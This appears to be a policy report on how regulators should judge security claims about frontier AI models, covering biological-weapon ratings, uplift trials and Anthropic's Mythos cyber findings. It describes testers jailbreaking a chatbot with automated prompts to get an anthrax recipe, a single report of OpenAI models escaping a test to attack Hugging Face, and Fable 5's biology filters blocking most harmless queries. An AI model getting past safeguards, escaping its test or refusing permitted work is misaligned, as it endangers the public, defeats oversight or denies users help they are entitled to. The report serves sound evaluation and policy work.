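# How Regulators Should Weigh Security Claims about Frontier AI Models

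## What a security claim about an AI model asserts, and who has to judge it

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A few companies build most of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. A model that can correct a program or explain a chemistry paper may also help somebody break into a network or make a weapon, and in 2026 companies and governments acted on that fear. In April Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but did not release it to the public because it worried that the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The US Commerce Department later imposed export controls on Mythos and a second Anthropic model, Fable.

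A security claim is a statement by a government or a developer that a model, or its maker, creates a danger to national or public security. A threat assessment is the reasoned document or finding that supports the claim, where one exists. Regulators and courts have to decide how far to believe such claims, but the people who know most about a model are usually its maker or a security agency, and both have a stake in the answer. The developer holds the model, the test logs and the records of use, while the agency may hold intelligence about who would misuse it. Outsiders cannot simply dismiss their claims, because often nobody else has any evidence.

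### Five links

Somebody who makes a security claim in order to get a model restricted is really asserting five things, often in a single sentence.

1. Capability: the model can do some dangerous thing, X.
2. Bypass: someone can get X out of the model despite the developer's protections.
3. Actor: some person, group or state wants X and has the other means that it takes, such as money, materials or access to a target.
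4. Harm: serious damage follows when that actor goes ahead.
5. Prevention: the proposed restriction would stop the damage, or a good part of it.

The claim is true only if all five links hold. A reader who gives each link an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole claim about a 33% chance (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). That may still be enough to act on if the damage would be very great, but it is much less than the confidence that an impressive test result tends to inspire.

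Suppose a developer reports that its new model writes working attack code against the control software of water plants, and a ministry proposes to ban the model's sale abroad. In the developer's careful test, one of twenty amateurs succeeded without AI and twelve of twenty succeeded with the model, so the capability is not in doubt. But if eleven of another twenty amateurs succeed with a rival model that anyone can download, even a ban that works perfectly would only lower a foreign attacker's chance of success from twelve in twenty to eleven in twenty. Running the developer's test on a thousand people would measure its own model's success rate more exactly, but it would not show how well the rival model works, whether an attacker can reach a plant's network, or whether the engineers there can run the pumps by hand.

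Uplift is how much more a person can do towards a harmful end with the model than without it. In the example, it is the rise from one success in twenty to twelve. Marginal risk is the risk that the model adds beyond what existing tools, including other models, already make possible. The only evidence for it in the example is one extra success in twenty. Where no comparable model exists, uplift and marginal risk are nearly the same, so evidence of capability is relevant to prevention, at least until a competitor catches up. To judge marginal risk, a reviewer therefore needs to see results from the same test run on the alternatives.

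The bypass link concerns safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. These are trained refusals, classifiers (separate programs that screen questions and answers) and monitoring of users. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to answer despite them. It is narrow if it unlocks one behaviour and universal if it unlocks a whole class of behaviours. In May 2026 The New York Times described four testers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's model-testing body, asking a chatbot for instructions for making anthrax. The chatbot refused. The testers then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it produced a list of equipment and a step-by-step recipe. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. Both results establish that specialists with purpose-built tools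 could get past the safeguards. They don't establish how long an amateur would need, and turning a recipe into a weapon would take further work.

Test results also depend on elicitation, the effort a tester makes to bring out a model's full ability. Weak elicitation understates that ability. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) summarises a July 2026 briefing in which UK AISI warned that tests run on small computing budgets can understate a model's cyber risk, and that readers should interpret any estimate of that risk in light of the budget behind it. Positive and negative results therefore deserve different weight, because eliciting an ability shows that the model has it, while failing to elicit it may only mean that the tester stopped too soon.

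Many developers set capability thresholds in advance in their safety policies. These are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger protections once a model reaches them. A company that announces that its model has crossed a threshold is making a security claim about its own product. It usually addresses capability and perhaps bypass, but leaves the actor, the harm and the remedy to others.

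### What a reviewer defers to

To defer is to accept another body's judgment, because of its expertise or legal role, without deciding the question afresh. The links call for different kinds of judgment, so there is no single amount of deference for courts to adjust, though people often argue as if there were.

Whether a model has a capability and whether its safeguards can be bypassed are questions of fact. UK AISI found, for example, that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than a skilled human hacker, who would usually take 20 hours. Another laboratory with the same models could repeat the exercise, so a court that accepts the finding is relying on something others can check. Claims about whether a hostile group will use a model, and how much damage would follow, are predictions. An agency may have intelligence that nobody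 outside has seen, which is a reason to listen to its forecast but also makes the forecast hard to test.

The choice of remedy is a separate question. An official who chooses to ban a model, rather than require better safeguards or limit who may use it, is deciding who will bear which burdens. Skill in testing models gives no special authority to make that decision, though a statute or an election may. A judge can accept that a model does X and that a foreign state wants X, and still ask why a milder measure would not be enough. How closely judges examine that question in practice depends on legal doctrines of deference.

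The standard of proof is how strongly the evidence must support a claim before someone may take a given action on it. For example, the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand further safeguards, or order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, on a serious and well-founded suspicion of "systemic risk", according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article relaying Politico's reporting. Such a suspicion falls well short of proof. The Commission counts four dangers as systemic risks: help with chemical, biological or nuclear attacks, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks, and mass manipulation.

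### Who makes the claims

Developers make the most detailed security claims about a model, since they have it before anyone else does. They have commercial reasons both to publish warnings and to withhold them. A warning can cost a company sales, but it also advertises how powerful the product is and may encourage legislators to write rules that a large company with a safety department can meet more easily than a small one.

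Rivals gain when a regulator restricts a company, and investors may have money in that company or in its rivals. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the export controls against Mythos and Fable to a struggle for influence among people close to President Trump, including his former AI adviser David Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. This is journalism about private conversations and is weak evidence on its own. But if it is even partly right, a reviewer has reason to ask who first brought a claim to the government and what that person stood to gain.

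Security agencies make claims that they often cannot document in public, and in the United States the roles of making such claims and advising on them are no longer clearly separate. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reports that Trump has set up a "Super Intelligence Force" (the phrase is his preferred name for AI), led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It has 120 days to recommend a federal response on matters that include cybersecurity, biosecurity and the way companies report breaches. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the appointment is part of a push to treat model safety as a national security matter that needs executive discretion and secrecy. Whatever its motive, the appointment creates a difficulty, because the official who oversees the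 intelligence agencies, and so a good part of the evidence for future security claims, now also leads the body that recommends what to do about them.

### Who reviews them

The American reviewer is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute. By October 2026 the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It tests models and writes standards, but Transformer points out that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to it. In the Mythos and Fable case, it seems to have tested a model days before the government acted and had little influence on the outcome.

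CAISI's position has since weakened. According to Transformer, the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments in June 2026. At the end of that month, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to two White House officials asking that it resume (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The halt may not have been total at first, because NIST lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released only on 16 June. In November, however, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that CAISI had stopped publishing and had no permanent head. Two former officials told the AP anonymously that CAISI's officials had recently begun reporting informally to the White House. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report by The Information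 that three senior CAISI officials would move there.

CAISI also has an interest of its own, because the mandate NIST publishes for it includes guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation and ensuring US dominance of international standards. This interest matters when CAISI tests a foreign competitor's model, though it does not make the measurements wrong.

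UK AISI has no regulatory power either, so it depends on the cooperation of the companies whose models it tests, which they do give. It was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing, and it published findings six days after Anthropic's announcement. Transformer notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, in the safety documents for their recent models, credit UK AISI with several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. UK AISI may have found more, but the developers write those documents, and CAISI cannot easily correct them because it is not allowed to publish. UK AISI is also close to the executive. Its chief technology officer advises the prime minister, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. It still publishes research, although it shares much of its work only with certain agencies and companies, so closeness to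 the executive does not by itself explain the difference between the two institutes.

Of the three reviewers, only the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has binding powers over models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and require access to them, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models* reports that the office's director, Lucilla Sioli, has said it may also restrict a model's availability in Europe in extreme cases, and that the Act does not cover military uses. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, and by November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on recent safety incidents. Yet even the AI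 Office relies first on the developer's own account. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports an open letter in which civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers complain that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and call for the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations.

Regulators of sectors such as vehicles, medicines or power grids have legal authority in their own fields but seldom have the means to examine a frontier model. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* quotes Jay Obernolte, the congressman behind the bill, describing CAISI's evaluations as a "regulatory toolbox" for these regulators. American road safety officials crash cars into walls, publish the data and use it to set standards. But the Associated Press reports that there is not yet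 a standard test of whether AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, behave safely in the real world.

Unlike the testing bodies, courts can set aside a government's decision. They employ no model testers, so they base their judgments on the documents and experts the parties present.

### The size of the expertise gap

FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two years before. IFP, a think tank that wants more money for CAISI, puts the centre's operating budget at $15 million. UK AISI has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, according to its own figures. At the exchange rate The New York Times used in May, £66 million is about $88 million, or nearly nine times the lower American figure and six times the higher one. The two American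 figures probably explain why press accounts of the ratio differ. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for UK AISI without stating a period. Transformer puts UK AISI's staff at more than three times CAISI's, which would mean CAISI has a few dozen people.

The Commission told Parliament that the EU's AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, most of whom have technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit, and tportal counted 37. Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the open letter, has recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030 (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The AI Office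 has the strongest legal powers but fewer technical staff than the British institute, which has none of those powers.

Headcount understates the problem in one respect, because reviewers and developers recruit from the same small group. UK AISI pays staff below its senior leadership at most £145,000 a year, and many of its staff turned down packages worth millions of dollars. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, sold an early stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and its value has since risen towards a possible $900 billion. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has told Congress that CAISI struggles to hire for the same reason. Obernolte's bill would give CAISI $20 million a year, but he thinks it needs nearer $100 million.

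Information is even scarcer. The New York Times reports that UK AISI's researchers do not learn how companies train their leading models, while the institute says it has "privileged access" to the companies' development approaches. Both may be true of different companies or different details, but in either case the developer chooses what to share. Money can also create dependence. OpenAI and Anthropic are to supply up to £200 million in model credits to a new British government laboratory for biosecurity, a field in which security claims are made about their models.

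### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator who rules on a security claim can err by restricting a model that is safe enough or by permitting one that is not. A model is safe enough, though not free of risk, if its marginal risk is small compared with what people would lose without it.

A mistaken ban on an AI model can reduce security as well as convenience. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that frontier AI helped officials in two British pilots find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities in government systems. A ban on these models would have left those vulnerabilities open for longer, and nobody would have traced a later break-in to the ban. A mistaken permission tends to be discovered through an incident, and the damage may fall on people who had no part in the decision. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from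 a test and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had no say in the test. Officials who fear blame will therefore lean towards restricting models, while those whose governments want their AI industries to lead the world will be under pressure to allow them.

The expertise gap makes both errors more likely. A tester on a small budget may stop before finding everything the model can do, and the regulator may then permit a model it should have held back. If the same regulator cannot check an alarming claim, it may restrict a harmless model because doing nothing looks reckless.

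## Biological weapons: developers who "cannot rule out" a danger

Nobody can test decisively whether an AI model would help someone make a biological weapon, because that would mean letting people try. Developers therefore tend to say only that they can no longer rule it out, and that they have applied stronger protections as a result.

A developer's statement that it "cannot rule out" a danger describes its evidence more than its model. Tests can show that a model is dangerous, show that it is safe enough, or leave the question open. A developer that acts on "cannot rule out" treats the model as dangerous while the question is still open. Similarly, a hospital may isolate a patient while it waits for laboratory results, and the isolation does not prove that the patient is infected.

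### From Opus 4 to Opus 5.5

Anthropic applied this rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Under the previous level, it had trained models to refuse dangerous requests and guarded against opportunistic theft of their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. ASL-3 requires defences against sophisticated attackers short of a state. Anthropic's safety policy requires the higher level if a model reaches a capability threshold or if the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below it. Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company had started preparing the protections while its latest model still did not require them.

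The model's test results had improved, and Anthropic later explained that it could no longer confidently rule out the model helping people with a basic scientific background to acquire biological weapons. According to a summary of the company's 2025 *System card*, the safety document that accompanies a model, the tests included knowledge questions, red-teaming (in which specialists try to draw dangerous help out of the model) and trials in which people planned how to acquire a weapon. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist: "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky". TIME added that Anthropic could lower the protections if further testing justified it.

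OpenAI followed in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a tool that browses the web and runs programs on a user's behalf. OpenAI treated it as "High" in biology and chemistry, a level it defines as the ability to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, but said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do so. OpenAI repeated the wording for GPT-5 and has since made similar statements about cyber capability. Press coverage omitted this qualification; Fortune (2025), for example, reported that the rating means the model can give novices meaningful assistance. An official who knew the claim only from such coverage would believe that OpenAI had demonstrated the danger.

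By June 2026 Anthropic had split the question into two categories of capability. Its *System Card* (2026) covers a model released to the public as Fable 5, with extra safeguards, and to vetted partners as Mythos 5. Under the card's definitions, a model has "CB-1" capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy a chemical or biological weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. It has "CB-2" capabilities if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need to recruit from, whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons of that kind.

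Anthropic classifies Mythos 5 as CB-1 "by default", unless compelling evidence points the other way. It concluded that the model falls short of CB-2, but called this judgment much less clear than for earlier models. It also said that Mythos 5 without safeguards can significantly help well-resourced threat actors. Because all three claims appear in the same document, a regulator who relies on "Anthropic's warning" has to specify whether that means the default classification, the CB-2 conclusion or the claim about threat actors.

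Anthropic's wording has also shifted from one model to the next. On 1 September, it judged that Mythos 5.1 "has CB-1 capabilities". Three weeks later, in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the company went back to saying that it treats the model as having them. It found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not overcome several weaknesses that had kept the earlier model below CB-2. Because the newer judgment relies on the older one, if Anthropic was wrong about Mythos 5.1, it is probably wrong about Opus 5.5 in the same direction. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report. Anyone comparing two "not CB-2" findings should therefore check that both use the same version of the threshold.

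A rating also doesn't determine what protections a model gets. Anthropic gave Opus 5, released in July, the same pair of ratings as Mythos 5. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) noted that Opus 5 looked marginally better than Mythos 5 on virology, and asked why Fable 5 should need stricter biology classifiers. Anthropic attributed the difference to Opus 5's other limitations, such as a tendency to over-engineer its designs. That may be a good reason, but it is the company's internal judgment, and outsiders cannot derive it from the rating.

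### What each kind of test supports

Knowledge tests are the easiest evidence to gather. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions that include images, Mythos 5 scored 0.56 against an expert average of 0.221. It scored 0.77 and 0.91 on two longer design tasks, where Anthropic counts anything above 0.80 as notable, and on a DNA-design test it fell short of even the threshold that the company labels "low concern". Two of the four results were therefore below Anthropic's thresholds, but the CB-1 rating did not change. Anthropic attributes the 0.77 to shorter answers that skipped steps the marking scheme rewards, and it gives more weight to other evidence. Both points are reasonable. But if a high score supports the rating and a low score does not count against it, a regulator should give the scores little weight. At most they support the capability link by showing that the model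 holds relevant knowledge, but they do not measure whether a person can use that knowledge.

Expert red-teaming comes closer to real use. Two biologists rated Mythos 5 as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist or better, and a panel from the consultancy Deloitte found it more capable than its predecessor. The same reviewers found invented citations, arithmetic errors and over-optimistic plans that they had to make the model retract. A beginner might miss such mistakes. In the chemistry tests, Anthropic observed that the model helped users more when they already knew more. Red-teaming therefore supports the capability link for the skilled users relevant to CB-2, but it is weak evidence about the beginners relevant to CB-1.

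In written-plan uplift trials, people produce a plan and independent experts grade it. Anthropic gave seven chemists with doctorates access to Mythos 5, gave three others only the internet, and reports significant uplift. With only three people in the comparison group, one unusually good or bad chemist could change the result. In the biology trial, five teams of three worked with the model, and none produced a plan free of critical gaps. Anthropic calls these participants non-experts, but each biology team included someone with a biology doctorate, so neither trial tested the people the CB-1 definition describes.

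Anthropic considers its strongest single sign of CB-2 capability to be the result of a defensive exercise about protecting a crop against a hypothetical disease. Six biologists, each paired with a language-model expert, had 16 hours for the task. Three were specialists in plant disease and three were generalists, and two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams. Anthropic infers that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But all six teams had the model, so the result could also mean that the task never rewarded specialist knowledge much. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, but no team did it without AI.

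These trials support a claim about uplift in planning. Anthropic acknowledges that it could not test in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work. Most participants used a version of the model with its safeguards removed, so their results indicate what someone would gain after getting past the safeguards and have no bearing on the bypass link.

### A trial at the laboratory bench

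*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether beginners with AI do better at physical laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers. Everybody first took a four-hour course in using language models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory, where they worked alone, without protocols or teaching. The assessors did not know which group had produced the samples.

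The five tasks model the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus of a kind common in gene therapy. Participants measured small volumes of liquid, grew cells, assembled DNA, produced the virus and measured RNA. The researchers had chosen success in the middle three tasks as the primary endpoint in advance.

Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI either cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. On single tasks, the group with AI usually did somewhat better. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the group without, a difference just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of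 the 22 intermediate steps, a larger share of the AI group reached the step.

Because so few people finished, the researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model they had not planned beforehand. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). They put the probability that AI helps at all at 85.5%.

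Neither the trial's success rates (5.2% with AI, 6.6% without) nor the pooled estimate of 1.42 is enough to dismiss or confirm the developers' warnings. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without, and a panel of experts and forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. Because the actual rates were so low, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds, which would have meant nine or ten successes in the AI group. The pooled estimate is more sensitive, but its interval includes no effect and even a reduction in success. The results do count against large effects, such as chatbots turning beginners into virologists in 2025, because only four of the 77 participants with AI succeeded.

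The trial is directly relevant to the warnings of 2025, since participants could use Claude Opus 4 throughout and GPT-5 for the last two weeks. It is much less relevant to Mythos 5. The models of 2025 often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and later models may do so less often. Novices may also not have used everything the models could do: 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A trial of novices also does not measure how much a model helps an expert team, which is the subject of CB-2. Hong and colleagues caution against reading their results as an estimate of worst-case risk. The trial could also overstate the risk, because it excluded obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so even a participant who completed every task had not shown that they could do the whole job.

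Participants could switch freely between three companies' models, so the trial measures the uplift from frontier models as a group, compared with the internet alone. It does not measure the marginal risk of any one model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, though the researchers say that funders had no authority over the design.

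A larger trial would narrow the interval but would not settle whether a model is CB-1, because the definition sets no numerical threshold. Anthropic asks whether a model can "significantly help", and nobody outside the company can say whether raising success by 42% would qualify. Until a developer states in advance how large an effect would count, the same result can support either conclusion.

### Precaution and its critics

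The case for precaution rests largely on timing. Hong and colleagues finished their sessions in August 2025 and published in February 2026, and Anthropic released Mythos 5 less than four months later. A regulator who waits for laboratory trials will usually be judging a model that its developer has already replaced. If the possible harm is a mass-casualty attack, waiting also risks other people's lives. *Risky Business*, by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction, praises OpenAI for giving ChatGPT agent the higher rating without definitive evidence, and calls such caution essential.

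There is also some evidence for the actor link. Anthropic cites the 2026 threat assessment in which US intelligence agencies judged that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development* reports that the company blocked scientists who had used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". This is Anthropic's own account, and "could support" does not establish what the scientists intended or how much the models added to what they knew.

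A sceptic can reply that the warnings rest on tests of knowledge and planning, and that Hong and colleagues found a gap between performance on those tests and performance in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues had chosen their models partly for high scores on the Virology Capabilities Test. Defenders of precaution can answer that the gap will shrink as models improve. That is plausible, but it is a forecast about future models and gives no evidence about a current one.

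The sceptics' more serious complaint is that nothing could prove "cannot rule out" wrong. If a model does well on a test, the developer worries more, and if it does badly, the tester may not have tried hard enough. This complaint has force for CB-1, because Anthropic starts from the presumption and has not said what result would overturn it. It has less force for CB-2, where Anthropic reached a negative conclusion based on weaknesses that outsiders can test: the model seldom had novel ideas, and it continued with plans after detecting flaws in them. MCNAIR, which reviewed the CB-2 finding for Mythos 5.1, encouraged Anthropic to work with third parties on new tests, enlarge its human trials and conduct independent risk assessments. So far developers, who have an interest in the outcome, have designed most of the tests and interpreted the results, although outside bodies contribute. For instance,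 the biosecurity group SecureBio tested ChatGPT agent, according to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*.

Precaution also harms people, even when a company imposes it only on its own product. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August, about two months later, the company cut the blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. By the company's own reckoning, then, most of the blocks had been unnecessary, and they had hindered researchers with harmless questions. Defenders of precaution can point out that Anthropic reversed much of it, but Anthropic could change its own filter. A government that had written the original block into law would probably have needed much longer.

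### What a regulator may infer

When a developer says it "cannot rule out" a danger, a regulator learns that the tests which used to reassure the developer no longer do, but not how likely the danger is. Suppose a company's policy requires 95% confidence that a model lies below a threshold. A 6% chance that it lies above the threshold would trigger the protections, as would a 60% chance, and the company might publish the same sentence in both cases. The regulator should ask for the developer's own estimate of the probability and the size of effect it has in mind. OpenAI used the same words for GPT-5 as for ChatGPT agent, but a second open question does not make the danger any better established.

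A developer needs very little evidence to restrict its own product. On the same evidence, a regulator could go further and require the company to keep its safeguards in place, protect the model's weights and report failures for as long as it says it cannot rule out the danger. The duty would rest on the company's own statement, and the company could end it by producing better evidence. But if candid statements create legal duties, companies will make fewer of them or test less. It would be safer to impose the duty when a model reaches a set level of performance on tests that every comparable developer must run.

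Rules that bind other companies need more evidence. Anthropic's rating of Mythos 5 is not evidence about a rival's model until somebody runs the same tests on that model. The rating may justify requiring the rival to run those tests, because testing is a small burden compared with the harm and produces the missing information. Before banning or restricting the rival's model, a regulator should have positive evidence of uplift, measured on the kind of people the rule is meant to stop and compared with what they could get elsewhere. If an equally capable model is available without safeguards, the case for restricting a single company is weaker and the case for a common rule is stronger, provided the rule can reach that model, though no rule can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

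A bare "cannot rule out" would hardly amount to the serious and well-founded suspicion that the EU's AI Act requires, because it reflects an absence of evidence. Anthropic's positive finding about well-resourced actors comes much closer. The company thinks that a highly capable state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting at Mythos 5's biological capabilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. It does not believe that such states are prioritising this, or that the risk is higher than for other models on the market. Stricter screening of users' questions would not stop someone who had stolen the weights and ran the model on their own computers. A regulator who accepts the finding should therefore look first at how well the company guards the weights.

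## Cyber capability: the warnings about Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

Warnings about hacking are easier to check than warnings about biological weapons, because a tester can let a model attack a simulated network without hurting anyone. A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use, and a zero-day is one that the software's makers don't yet know about. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw, for example to run the attacker's commands on someone else's computer. A model may be good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them, so a reviewer still has to know which ability a test measures. The evidence about Anthropic's Mythos differs a good deal between the two.

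### What Anthropic claimed in April

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. OpenAI had set a precedent in 2019, when it released GPT-2 in stages over about nine months because it feared misuse. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to selected organisations through its Project Glasswing programme, so that they could fix their software before other developers had similar models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in credits to use the model.

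Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The technical evidence came from the company's own researchers, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. In one experiment, they asked models to write exploits for flaws that Mozilla had already fixed in its Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 when they re-ran the experiment.

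In another experiment, they gave each model one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash it caused from 1 to 5. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes in grades 1 and 2 and one in grade 3. Mythos Preview caused 595 in grades 1 and 2, and in ten fully patched programs it reached grade 5, which means complete control over what the program does next.

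Carlini and colleagues also report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit overnight and had a working one by morning. This is relevant to uplift, but it is an anecdote about AI company employees, and nobody measured what they could have done with an older model.

### What outsiders could verify

In April outsiders could verify very little. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic published a 244-page model card, but this was the developer's own account. Over 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, and Anthropic withheld the details because they would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that this made some of their claims difficult to verify.

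Anthropic offered two substitutes. Security contractors it hired reviewed 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. Anthropic also published hashes of some of the reports and exploits. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a document. Nobody can recover the document from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had the same text in April. A matching hash doesn't prove that the flaw is serious or that thousands of others exist. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, observed in June that Anthropic's original research had named only one entry in the CVE list, the standard public register of known flaws.

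In *Project Glasswing* (2026), its progress report of 22 May, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Independent security firms, or in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of these. They found that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were both real and as serious as the model had rated them. The 89% agreement reported in April had therefore made the model's ratings look more accurate than they were.

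The people who maintain the software were more sceptical still. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) of VulnCheck examined the public ledger in which Anthropic records its findings. Of the flaws that both had rated, the model rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Maintainers may play down flaws in their own software, but they also know whether an attacker could ever reach the faulty code.

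Anthropic also keeps a public dashboard of its progress. The May figures for reports and patches below come from a copy on Openwall (2026), a site that hosts security mailing lists. The November figures come from the dashboard itself, which now also includes flaws found by Anthropic's other models (Anthropic, 2026).

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by a model | 23,019 | 37,966 |
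| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

By November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the flagged flaws and confirmed 94.2% of them. However, Anthropic counts a flaw as confirmed even if somebody else had already reported it, or if the maintainer is unlikely to fix it because attackers can't normally reach it. Of the 5,087 reports sent to maintainers, 3,225 had not gone through this outside review, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings.

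The security expert Bruce Schneier finds the low number of patches suspicious, writing in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that "there's something fishy about the data." He also objects to the company's refusal to release details. Anthropic's explanation is that many maintainers are overworked volunteers, some of whom asked it to slow down. Garrity found that the dashboard counted 421 patched flaws when the ledger showed 202, a discrepancy that overwork doesn't explain. Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, in bulk, so delays in updating it may account for some of the gap.

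Each patch at least means that someone outside Anthropic thought the flaw was worth fixing. Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model. A reviewer can accept that Mythos Preview finds many real flaws, but should reduce Anthropic's counts of serious flaws by a third to a half. Outsiders still cannot check the further claim that Glasswing's partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their own software.

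### The simulated attacks

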